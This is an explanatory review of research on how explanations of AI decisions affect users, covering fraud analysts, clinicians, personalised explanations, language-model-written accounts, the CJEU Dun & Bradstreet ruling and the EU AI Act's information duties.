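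Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different results because people paid more attention to the explanations in one than in the other. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the advice. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud during the actual task, most preferred the similar meals, as in the stand-in task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations.

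Explanations did help in the actual task, raising accuracy from 68% to 74%. But online workers did both tasks, so the experiment didn't compare different groups of people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) made that comparison in a tutoring task, and online recruits surprisingly did better overall than experienced tutors. This is a good reason not to assume that one group can represent the other.

### How far three analysts can be generalised

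The three analysts were the only staff available for this work, so the second study is good evidence about that team at that time. The 500 payments per condition make the estimates for these three people more precise, but are little evidence of how a fourth analyst would behave. Statistical models that adjusted for differences between the three gave the same results, which makes it less likely that one unusual analyst caused the slowdown.

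The interviews suggest that a fourth analyst could well have behaved differently, since the three had the same job title and task but each used the same explanations in a different way. One used them as pointers to data worth checking. Another ignored them once they stopped making sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read and double-checked them all.

With only three people, the researchers also couldn't give each condition to a separate group. The analysts worked through the conditions in order, so practice may explain some of the speed gained with the score. SHAP came first among the explanations and the sham ones came last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations. The researchers calculated statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) for decision time but not for regret, so they may have missed a modest benefit.

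The analysts' daily work also differs from the experiment. They normally get feedback on their mistakes, which might teach them to use explanations better. Their managers keep changing the goal, and may want faster reviews during a sales rush such as Black Friday. A single set of costs can't represent these changes, and an explanation that takes 15 extra seconds may be worth the time only when work is quiet.

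All this supports only the narrow conclusion that these three methods did not measurably help these analysts with payments the model was unsure about. The result doesn't cover other kinds of explanation, or other jobs at the same retailer. A developer looking for faults in the fraud model might find SHAP very useful.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on financial crime mostly reports opinions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that analysts who look for money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money) found SHAP plots slow to read and said written summaries helped them form a first hypothesis faster. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations that traced a path between transactions higher than lists of features. Both results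 are plausible, but LIME was also rated well, so neither shows that analysts would catch more criminals.

Medicine has better tests, but their results conflict. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). The study made the same comparison as the fraud studies, but with far more experts and a positive result. However, not all the dermatologists benefited from the explanations; 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

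A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study with a result closer to the fraud result. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and adding a heat map raised it only slightly more, to 88.5%. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations also made no significant difference to how often participants accepted advice, although they welcomed the explanations. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that they read the reasons instead of checking the advice. Professional habits may protect against this. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts who link crimes to a common offender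 often checked the AI's suggestions using their traditional methods.

Some of the most impressive results come from weaker study designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy and read about 25% faster with heat maps. But they had already read the same scans once without heat maps, so memory could explain part of both gains. Many researchers don't test how explanations affect users at all. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found none that examined whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions.

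*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that AI improved human performance more in experiments where it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This is evidence that the fraud result isn't typical. However, the meta-analysis compared different studies, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results: an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains useful information that the person doesn't already have. In its reanalysis of two earlier experiments, explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could see for themselves.

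That fits the fraud analysts, who could already see the payment's details and, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect, were picking up the same signals as the model. In the interviews, they asked for information they lacked, such as how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments and whether the listed reasons matched their team's past decisions.

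## Fitting explanations to the individual reader

The three fraud analysts had the same job and task, yet each used the explanations differently. If colleagues differ this much, it may make sense to fit explanations to the person instead of the job. A designer then has to decide whether to fit them to the reader's knowledge, her personality or what she is trying to do at that moment. This decision matters more now that language models can easily write a separate explanation for every reader.

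### Knowledge and goals

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that most lists of stakeholders fail to separate what people know from what they need. Such a list might match developers with tools for finding a model's mistakes, though an auditor who knows much less about machine learning may want the same tools. A category such as "consumers" of a model puts doctors and patients together, although they probably need different explanations. Ranking people from novice to expert is no better, because it ignores what they have learned from experience.

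Their framework therefore describes knowledge and needs separately. It divides knowledge into formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) and personal (from people's own lives). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data (such as medicine) or the *milieu*, the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter the system. For example, a nurse may have formal knowledge of sepsis, instrumental knowledge of the hospital's monitors and personal memories of patients who got worse overnight, but know nothing about how a model learns.

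The framework describes needs at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- complying with rules
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how the system uses one's data
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or learning the model's strengths and limits. A task can serve several objectives. For instance, detecting discrimination helps both a person who wants to contest a decision and one who is deciding whether to act on a prediction.

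Suppose a nurse answers a sepsis alarm at three in the morning and later that month sits on the committee that reviews the alarm. The framework would describe her two situations roughly like this:

| | Answering the alarm | Reviewing the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nursing, hospital equipment and past patients, but little machine learning | The same |
| Objective | Deciding how to act on the output | Improving the model |
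| Task | Judging whether this prediction is reliable | Learning the model's strengths and limits |
| Useful explanation | This patient's worrying readings, and how often such alarms are right | The patients the model missed, and what they had in common |

The nurse is new to machine learning, so both explanations should be worded without equations, but what they contain depends on her objective. A designer who knew only her job, or only her level of knowledge, couldn't tell which explanation to give her.

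The nurse has arguably changed role, since she is now responsible for the alarm instead of a patient, so the criticism applies more to job titles than to roles that can change from moment to moment. But Suresh and colleagues also point out that people's needs can change within the same role as they get used to a model. The nurse may need to be told in her first week that most alarms are false, but after a year she no longer needs to be told.

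The researchers developed the framework from published research and their own discussions. They checked that it could describe the people and needs in 58 papers. This shows that the categories fit the literature, but not that explanations designed with them work better. Treating trust as a goal is also questionable, because a nurse is better off distrusting a bad model.

### Age, experience and personality

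A short questionnaire can measure personality, which makes it an appealing basis for personalising explanations. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such characteristics matter. The study asked 149 online participants to imagine working for a social media company. A classifier had labelled 100 comments as toxic or non-toxic, and LIME, one of the methods the fraud analysts had used, highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each label. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many comments as they could, and could correct the labels. Afterwards they rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, and answered 12 questions that tested that understanding.

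The researchers also checked whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted these results. None reliably predicted how much people engaged with the system or trusted it. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted actual understanding, with older people and more open people scoring lower. Scores on the 15-point test fell by about two-thirds of a point for every ten years of age. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores, so they would be of little help to a designer in predicting how well a particular reader would understand.

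Even that may overstate the value of openness. It seems odd that more open-minded people would understand less, and the ten-question personality test measures openness less reliably than longer tests do. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that the test measured something other than openness.

They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that researchers should first work out the needs of larger groups such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators. They also note that few people would fill in a long questionnaire for a system they use once, and that nobody yet knows which changes would help an older reader.

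Everyone in the study saw the same kind of explanation, so the results can't show whether a tailored one would have helped. Nearly all participants also rated their AI experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the finding that experience had no effect is weak evidence about engineers.

### Students who skip the explanation

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) changed the explanations to suit a type of reader. They worked with a program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which every value has to obey a set of rules, as in a sudoku. The program gives students hints, along with up to six pages on why and how it chose each hint.

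Earlier research on the same program had found that less conscientious students learned more when they could read explanations, whereas more conscientious students learned less. Students with a low *need for cognition*, meaning little inclination towards mental effort, paid less attention to the explanations. Bahel and colleagues therefore recruited students who scored below the median on both traits, expecting them to benefit from the explanations but rarely open them.

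In the original version, students had to click a button to see an explanation. In the personalised version, the first page of the explanation opened beside the hint, and students who tried to close it within 27 seconds saw a box with a message urging them to keep reading. Both versions used the same explanation text.

| | Original version | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 16 | 20 |
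| Went beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 s | 34.1 s |
| Average learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The learning gain is a student's improvement between two tests, divided by the largest improvement possible. The difference is statistically significant and, at 2.88 standard deviations, far above the paper's own threshold of 1.2 for a "very large" effect. It would be wise to wait for another team to repeat this result, particularly because the change being tested was so small.

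It's also unclear how much of the learning came from reading the explanations. Students who looked at them for longer tended to learn more, but the two students in the control group who looked longest learned very little. The reminder box probably contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed it.

More importantly for personalisation, the experiment included no students high in these traits. If the personalised version would help them just as much, the program should open the page for everybody without measuring personality. The earlier finding that conscientious students learned less with explanations suggests that it wouldn't help them, but only an experiment that tests both versions on both types of student could settle this.

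Nine students in the control group never opened an explanation, and three of them said they hadn't noticed the button. A more visible button might have helped those three, with no need to test their personalities.

### Readers with and without a background in AI

Knowledge of AI seems a more promising basis than personality, but it doesn't always have the effect a designer would expect. In a study by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), *The Who in XAI*, people with and without an AI background watched three simulated robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots took exactly the same steps and differed only in how they explained them:

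- One gave reasons for its actions in plain language.
- One described its actions in plain language without giving reasons.
- One showed only numbers, the estimated values of the possible actions.

The program behind the robots always took the action with the highest value, so these values show which action scored highest but not why it was good.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, and the people with an AI background were more likely to do so. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses an earlier version of the study, explains that people who knew AI associated numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. People who didn't know AI thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

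This is a problem for the most obvious form of personalisation, giving technical readers numbers and everybody else sentences. Technical readers might well prefer the numbers and still come away with too high an opinion of the system. However, participants rated qualities such as how intelligent and friendly the robots seemed, and made no decisions with a robot's help. The study therefore shows what impressed people, but not whether it would have led them into mistakes.

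Other studies found smaller differences between experts and non-experts. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), both groups preferred explanations based on a robot's probability of success to technical ones, though non-experts' preference was much stronger. Experts gave higher ratings to standalone explanations, while non-experts preferred counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened otherwise.

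*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), a survey covering 14 systems, found that people comfortable with technology wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software than other people did. But they wanted about as many explanations of AI systems as everyone else. An AI background may therefore affect which explanation suits a reader without making her less likely to want one.

### Why the findings differ

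The three main studies seem to disagree about whether readers' characteristics matter, but they asked different questions.

| | Differences studied | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmo and colleagues | Age, gender, experience and personality, with one kind of explanation | Checking labels on comments | Engagement, trust, and felt and tested understanding |
| Bahel and colleagues | Two ways of presenting explanations, to students with similar traits | Learning an algorithm | Attention and test scores |
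| Ehsan and colleagues | AI background and three kinds of explanation | Watching robots | Impressions of the robots |

The studies measured different traits. Nimmo and colleagues didn't measure need for cognition, which they say might matter more than the traits they chose. The tasks also required different amounts of effort. Anyone can see why a classifier might flag a word such as "bastard", so even an inattentive reader can follow the explanation. Reading six pages about how a tutoring program chose a hint takes more effort, and a reader's willingness to make that effort could easily affect what she learns.

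A personal characteristic can affect one outcome but not another. For example, a background in AI may change how intelligent a robot seems to people without changing how well they work with it. Only the student experiment, the smallest of the three studies, linked a change in the explanation to performance on a task that people wanted to do well.

None of this supports using detailed personality profiles. The case for distinguishing readers by knowledge and goal is stronger, as the nurse's two situations suggest. Bahel and colleagues also describe an experiment with a simulated AI system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations than their clinicians did. This finding again concerns preferences, but a designer can act on a difference between such broad groups without testing anyone's personality.

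### One prediction, three written accounts

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, use language models to produce a different account of the same medical prediction for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Their system, XstrAI, works in five steps:

1. A conventional machine-learning model makes a prediction about diabetes or stroke from a patient's data, and SHAP scores the inputs.
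2. A program records this evidence on an "ExplanationCard". The card contains the prediction, the patient's data, the SHAP scores, the meaning of each input and a list of claims that the text must not make. All three accounts use the same evidence.
3. A language model called the Framer plans the account for one audience, including its order, tone and warnings.
4. A second language model, the Narrator, writes the account from the card and the plan.
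5. A third, the Reviewer, compares the draft with the card. It either accepts the draft or sends it back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, at most twice.

The Reviewer checks that the draft contains no invented information and preserves the direction and relative size of each SHAP score. It also checks that the draft describes the model's behaviour without diagnosing the patient or asserting causes, gives no medical or lifestyle advice, and uses language that suits the audience.

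In one stroke case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for the model's positive result, though both had lowered the score. The Reviewer caught the error and told the Narrator to separate the inputs that raised the score from those that lowered it. The mistake is easy to make and hard for a patient to notice, since most people expect high blood pressure to raise the risk of stroke.

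Language models also did most of the judging. Three models, from different families than the ones that wrote the accounts, each ranked 14 versions of the account for every case and audience, for a total of 1,872 rankings. They preferred XstrAI's accounts for clinicians and patients. For data scientists, a single instruction that named the audience did better than the full planning and review sequence. The judges could also usually identify the audience each account was written for. This shows that the texts differ in the expected ways, but not that they help their intended readers.

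Fifteen people took part in a preliminary survey, five for each audience. Each rated six of XstrAI's accounts for clarity, usefulness, trust and similar qualities. The "patients" were lay people without medical or technical training, not people waiting for a diagnosis. Participants reported whether they had understood the accounts, but they weren't tested on them and made no decisions based on them, so this small survey measured satisfaction.

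Other measurements suggest that XstrAI's explanations for patients could be simpler. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, readers need about twelve years of schooling to understand them. They need about ten for the texts from one of the simpler systems, which was given a single instruction to write for patients.

A good explanation can also make a weak model look better than it is. The diabetes model was right in only 68% of cases and the stroke model in 77%, on data where guessing would be right about half the time. The paper doesn't list overall accuracy among the items on the card, though a patient may need it more than the reasons for her own score.

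### A care worker's two moments

XstrAI adapts its explanations to the audience but not to the reader's situation. A clinician gets the same explanation however much time she has, so the system repeats the simplification that Suresh and colleagues criticise.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, pay more attention to the user's situation in the moment. They studied home care in Germany, partly because staff there work under time pressure and need both immediate help with tasks and long-term learning. They interviewed and observed six nursing staff with different qualifications and language backgrounds during regular shifts, wanting to include trainees and nursing assistants as well as registered nurses. They also interviewed six AI experts.

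A trainee on a home visit whose software suggests changing a patient's dose needs to know quickly whether the suggestion makes sense for this patient and whom to call if it doesn't. After her shift, she may want to learn how kidney function affects the dose, perhaps with examples and a few questions, so that she can judge the next suggestion herself. That lesson would get in the way during the visit, but if she only ever gets the short answer, she may stay dependent on the software.

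Some of what the researchers heard was about staffing and shifts rather than explanations, but they note that these conditions affect what explanations people need. A nurse covering for a missing colleague has the same knowledge, personality and job as the day before, but less time to read explanations.

Meske and colleagues turned their findings into ten design principles and illustrated them with five screen mock-ups. Care workers did not use a working system as part of the study, so it is better evidence of what they need than of which designs would meet those needs. The study also leaves open how a system would know whether a user wants help now or wants to learn more. The simplest solution is probably to let the user choose, for example with a button for each. Leake's 1991 program likewise relied on a person to state the purpose of an explanation.

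### Texts that drift from the model

Each adjustment to a reader can make an explanation less faithful to what the model did. Some adjustments are harmless. For example, XstrAI's explanations for patients leave out the exact input values, which most patients will not miss.

The order of the reasons is harder to judge. A patient can lose weight but can't become younger, so a helpful writer might mention weight first even if age contributed more to the model's score. By Leake's standard, that explanation is good because the patient can act on it, but she may conclude that weight mattered most to the model. Musicco and colleagues measured whether the explanations moved inputs that patients can change up the list. Telling the patient that the list starts with what she can change would solve most of the problem.

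The greatest danger comes from asking a language model why a prediction makes sense, because it can find a plausible medical reason for almost any prediction, including a wrong one. Meske and colleagues want AI systems to answer this question for practitioners, and to put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm "where appropriate". Their example is a suggested dose accompanied only by SHAP scores for age, blood pressure and kidney function. They are right that a nurse needs the medical reasoning as well. But when the pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, a fluent paragraph about why their risk was low could have reassured the doctors and hidden the fault.

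The safest solution is to write one passage on what influenced the model and another, clearly labelled, on the medical reasons for or against the suggestion. The second passage should be allowed to contradict the model. Meske and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask how designers can keep such explanations faithful, and who is responsible when a clear but imperfect one influences a serious decision.

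XstrAI's safeguards against drift are sensible. The evidence stays fixed, the Reviewer comes from a different model family than the Narrator, and the system keeps every draft so that someone can trace an error later. But the Reviewer compares the text only with the card. Nothing in this process checks whether the card's SHAP scores describe the model well, so an account can be faithful to the card and still describe the model poorly. Attribution methods can disagree widely about the same prediction, as Jesus and colleagues found with card payments.

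Plain language also makes explanations harder to check. Musicco and colleagues measured agreement between text and card, first with fixed rules and then with a language model. The language model generally found more agreement on the direction and order of the inputs, particularly in the accounts for patients, which often express these indirectly. The rules may have missed real agreement, or the language model may have counted agreement that wasn't there. People would have to check a sample to find out.

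A reader's own reaction is a poor check on whether an explanation has helped them understand. In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, how well people thought they understood the system barely correlated with how well they actually did (0.01). Trust correlated weakly with the feeling of understanding (0.20) and almost not at all with actual understanding (0.03). A system that rewrote its explanations until readers felt satisfied could therefore make them more trusting without teaching them anything. *Explainability Pitfalls* warns that a dishonest designer could do this deliberately by showing manipulated numbers to people who trust numbers.

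Ehsan and colleagues mention prompts that interrupt quick judgements and make people think, but the students' reminder box suggests that people easily dismiss such prompts. It would be more informative to ask the patient, after she has read the account of the stroke prediction, whether her blood pressure raised or lowered the score.

### Language models and the trusted engineer

Many of the professionals whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed went to engineers because prepared explanations had not met their needs. A language model could plausibly do part of an engineer's job. It can answer the same simple question many times and reword the answer for a lawyer or a nurse. It is also available at any hour, and users don't have to spend months building a friendly relationship with it first.

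An engineer can also supply unwritten facts, such as the reason for a threshold, and investigate questions that nobody has answered yet, such as the pathologists' question about crushed tissue. A language model that rewords the existing evidence would have had to guess or say that the answer was unknown.

XstrAI's accounts stay close to the evidence because the Narrator has to stick to the card, but this also limits the questions it can answer. If a patient wants to know whether the training data included people like her, a card about her own prediction is unlikely to contain the answer. A program with looser rules might answer anyway, and the patient couldn't tell whether the answer was made up. Developers could add more to the card, such as known gaps in the training data and test results for different groups. Fewer questions would then need an engineer, but someone would still have to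 collect the facts and handle questions the card doesn't cover.

Neither Musicco and colleagues nor Meske and colleagues compared a language model with an engineer. XstrAI also produces a finished text, whereas much of the value of sitting beside a developer came from being able to ask follow-up questions. The closest evidence is the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. An engineer can also mislead people, especially if she works for the vendor.

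A comparison would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give some users a language model with access to all the system's documentation, and others an hour with one of the system's engineers. They could then measure how well each group recognises the system's mistakes, and count how often the language model answered a question it should have passed to a person. Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to let language models handle the questions that the documentation answers and to keep a person available for the rest.

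## A refused phone contract and the EU rules on who is told what

An applicant rejected by an automated system can't sit beside its developers and ask simple questions, as P6 did in the *Stakeholder Playbook* interviews. She learns only what the company chooses to tell her or is legally required to. The European Union's highest court set out what the law requires in a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month.

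### What Dun & Bradstreet told CK

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in rating people's credit. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

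CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to this information when a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is based solely on automated processing. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for CK to understand where the score came from.

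That ruling became final, but the company told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had met its obligation. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw signs that the explanation described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. The information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, whereas the assessment that led to the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

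The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose other people's data as well as the company's method. In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

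### Why a formula is not enough

The GDPR uses the words "obtain an explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps judges interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. However, the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced.

The judges reached this conclusion in three steps. They first compared translations of the phrase "meaningful information". The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful, the Romanian word means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words emphasise importance. They treated these meanings as complementary. They then noted that Article 12 requires companies to communicate concisely and in plain language. Finally, they reasoned that the information must help a person use her right under Article 22(3) to give her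 point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which she can't do properly unless she understands the reasons for it.

The company therefore has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining.

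The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This would answer the question "What would it have done if x were different?" Hoffman and colleagues matched that question with curiosity in their table, but CK has a more practical reason to ask it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the company rates a customer's age, address and sex out of 100 and requires an average of at least 50. CK gets 60 for age, 20 for address and 55 for sex, so her average is (60 + 20 + 55) ÷ 3 = 45. If the company told her only that it weighted the factors equally, that would be true, but she wouldn't know which one led to the refusal. She would learn much more if it told her that, with the same age and sex, she would have passed with an address rating of 35 or higher. She could then check whether the company had her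 current address, or argue that where she lives is no reason to refuse her a phone contract.

Anyone with access to the system can also check whether this kind of explanation is faithful by changing the address and rerunning the calculation. But the company has some choice about which factors to mention. CK would also have passed with an age rating of 75, and a company that would rather not discuss addresses could mention only that. CK can't change her age, so the fact seems useless to her by the standard of Leake's local politician, who wanted causes he could act on. But a factor that someone can't change may be their best ground for contesting a decision.

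The words "actually applied" matter as much as the requirement for plain language. If the Vienna court confirms that the company calculated two different results for CK, the company has to explain the difference. A clear account of the wrong calculation would satisfy a reader but would not be faithful to the decision, which is the danger Jacovi and Goldberg described.

### Who may see the trade secret

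The expert's list would have given CK almost everything, including the formula. The company had a legitimate interest in keeping its method from competitors, and the list of other scores could have revealed personal data about people uninvolved in the case.

The Court of Justice held that a company can't settle this conflict by itself. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow this, because the rights must be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the outcome in advance.

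The people involved therefore need different things from the same calculation:

| Role | Task | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| CK | Understanding and contesting the refusal | The profile that led to the refusal, the data behind it, and the changes that would have got her the contract |
| The court or data protection authority | Checking the company's account and weighing CK's rights against the company's | Everything on the expert's list, with the company's reasons for calling any item secret |
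| Dun & Bradstreet | Answering CK without giving away its method | A ruling on what it must disclose, and to whom |

The company already knows how its method works, so it needs protection for the method instead of an explanation of it. The court needs the formula, which would have been of little use to CK, and probably needs an expert to interpret it, as the Vienna court did. Before relying on the assessment, the phone operator would have wanted to know that the same company had apparently also rated CK's credit as very good.

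A formula makes a poor explanation, so the company can often keep it secret and still tell CK what she needs to know. Telling one customer which changes would have altered the result reveals very little about the method, though a competitor who collected thousands of such answers could work out much of it.

This arrangement limits what CK can verify herself. The Vienna court had worried that her right would be useless if she couldn't verify what the company told her. The Court of Justice confirmed that she may check whether the data about her are correct, but it did not promise her enough material to reproduce the calculation. If the formula stays secret, she has to trust a court or an authority to compare the explanation with it. Her position resembles that of the professionals who relied on a trusted engineer, except that the court or authority doesn't work for the company.

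### How the AI Act divides information

CK had to ask for her explanation and then go to court for it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead specifies in advance who should receive most of the required information about systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and certain AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (Annex I). The Act might not have covered CK's score. The judges did not need to decide whether the company's automated calculation counted as AI.

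Most duties fall on providers and deployers, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines them. A *provider* develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

| Article | Recipient | What the recipient should get | Applies from |
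|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Staff of providers and deployers | Support in developing AI literacy | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| 11 | Authorities and certifying bodies | Technical documentation with which they can judge whether the system complies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13 | Deployers | Instructions for use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 and 26 | People who oversee the system | A system they can understand and monitor, plus training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |
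| 86 | People affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 on paper, with unclear effect |

The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, article by article. Under its *Article 13*, instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers. They must cover the system's limits in some detail:

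- the accuracy that the provider measured in tests and that deployers can expect
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, whether people use it as intended or misuse it in a predictable way
- how well it performs for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
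- information about the input data or the data used in training and testing, also "when appropriate"
- changes to the system that the provider has already planned

This is close to what the Playbook's participants and the pathologists asked for. The word "foreseeable" could matter a lot, because a provider whose users had asked about crushed tissue, as the pathologists did, would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen a problem with it.

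The article has no entry for trainers, so a hospital's trainer would have to rely on the instructions that the hospital received as deployer. Under *Article 26*, the hospital must follow those instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the final text, Article 14(4) requires providers to enable overseers to properly understand what the system can and can't do. Together, these articles create the link between testing and training that the Patriot program lacked. However, they would not have bound the US Army, and the Act exempts purely military systems.

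The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, uses the words "failure modes". In certain cases, such as when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, that company takes over the legal duties of a provider. The original provider must then tell the company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Deployers and their trainers have to rely on the more general wording of Article 13.

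Inspectors get the most access. The amended Act lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and to explain them. During an inspection, its officials may also question staff and record their answers. The AI Office supervises only some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these, officials have a legal right to the kind of access P6 got informally. Deployers get the provider's contact details in the instructions for use, but Article 13 doesn't oblige the provider to answer their questions.

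*Article 86* gives affected people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

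Article 86 differs from the GDPR in two ways that would matter to someone like CK. The GDPR provision that helped her covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions an employee makes after looking at a score. The AI Act also makes the deployer responsible for the explanation. In CK's case, the deployer might have been the phone operator, which had refused her but may have known nothing about how Dun & Bradstreet calculated its scores. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already gives a person the same right.

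### What applies in October 2026

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Most duties for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for systems under Annex I. They explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13, 14, 25 and 26. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system today therefore can't yet demand the instructions described in Article 13.

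A high-risk system already on the market before the AI Act's new application dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of the same model get the same exemption. A provider who launches a scoring system in 2027 could still sell it in 2029 without the instructions the Act otherwise requires, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

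The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The article belongs to Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social ministry, gives that date but predates the Omnibus. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start in December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that Annex III already lists credit assessment. The company could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that an old system is exempt anyway. Both arguments have some support in the text, and a court may have to choose between them.

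The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the original article obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists AI literacy among the rules that authorities have been able to enforce since that date, though the duty is now easier to meet.

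Employers must still consider what their staff know, the context in which staff will use a system and the people it will affect. This is the closest the Act comes to the idea that an explanation depends on its reader and purpose. It's a pity that lawmakers softened this article, because until December 2027 it is the main rule in the Act that requires anyone to prepare a nurse or a loan officer for working with AI.

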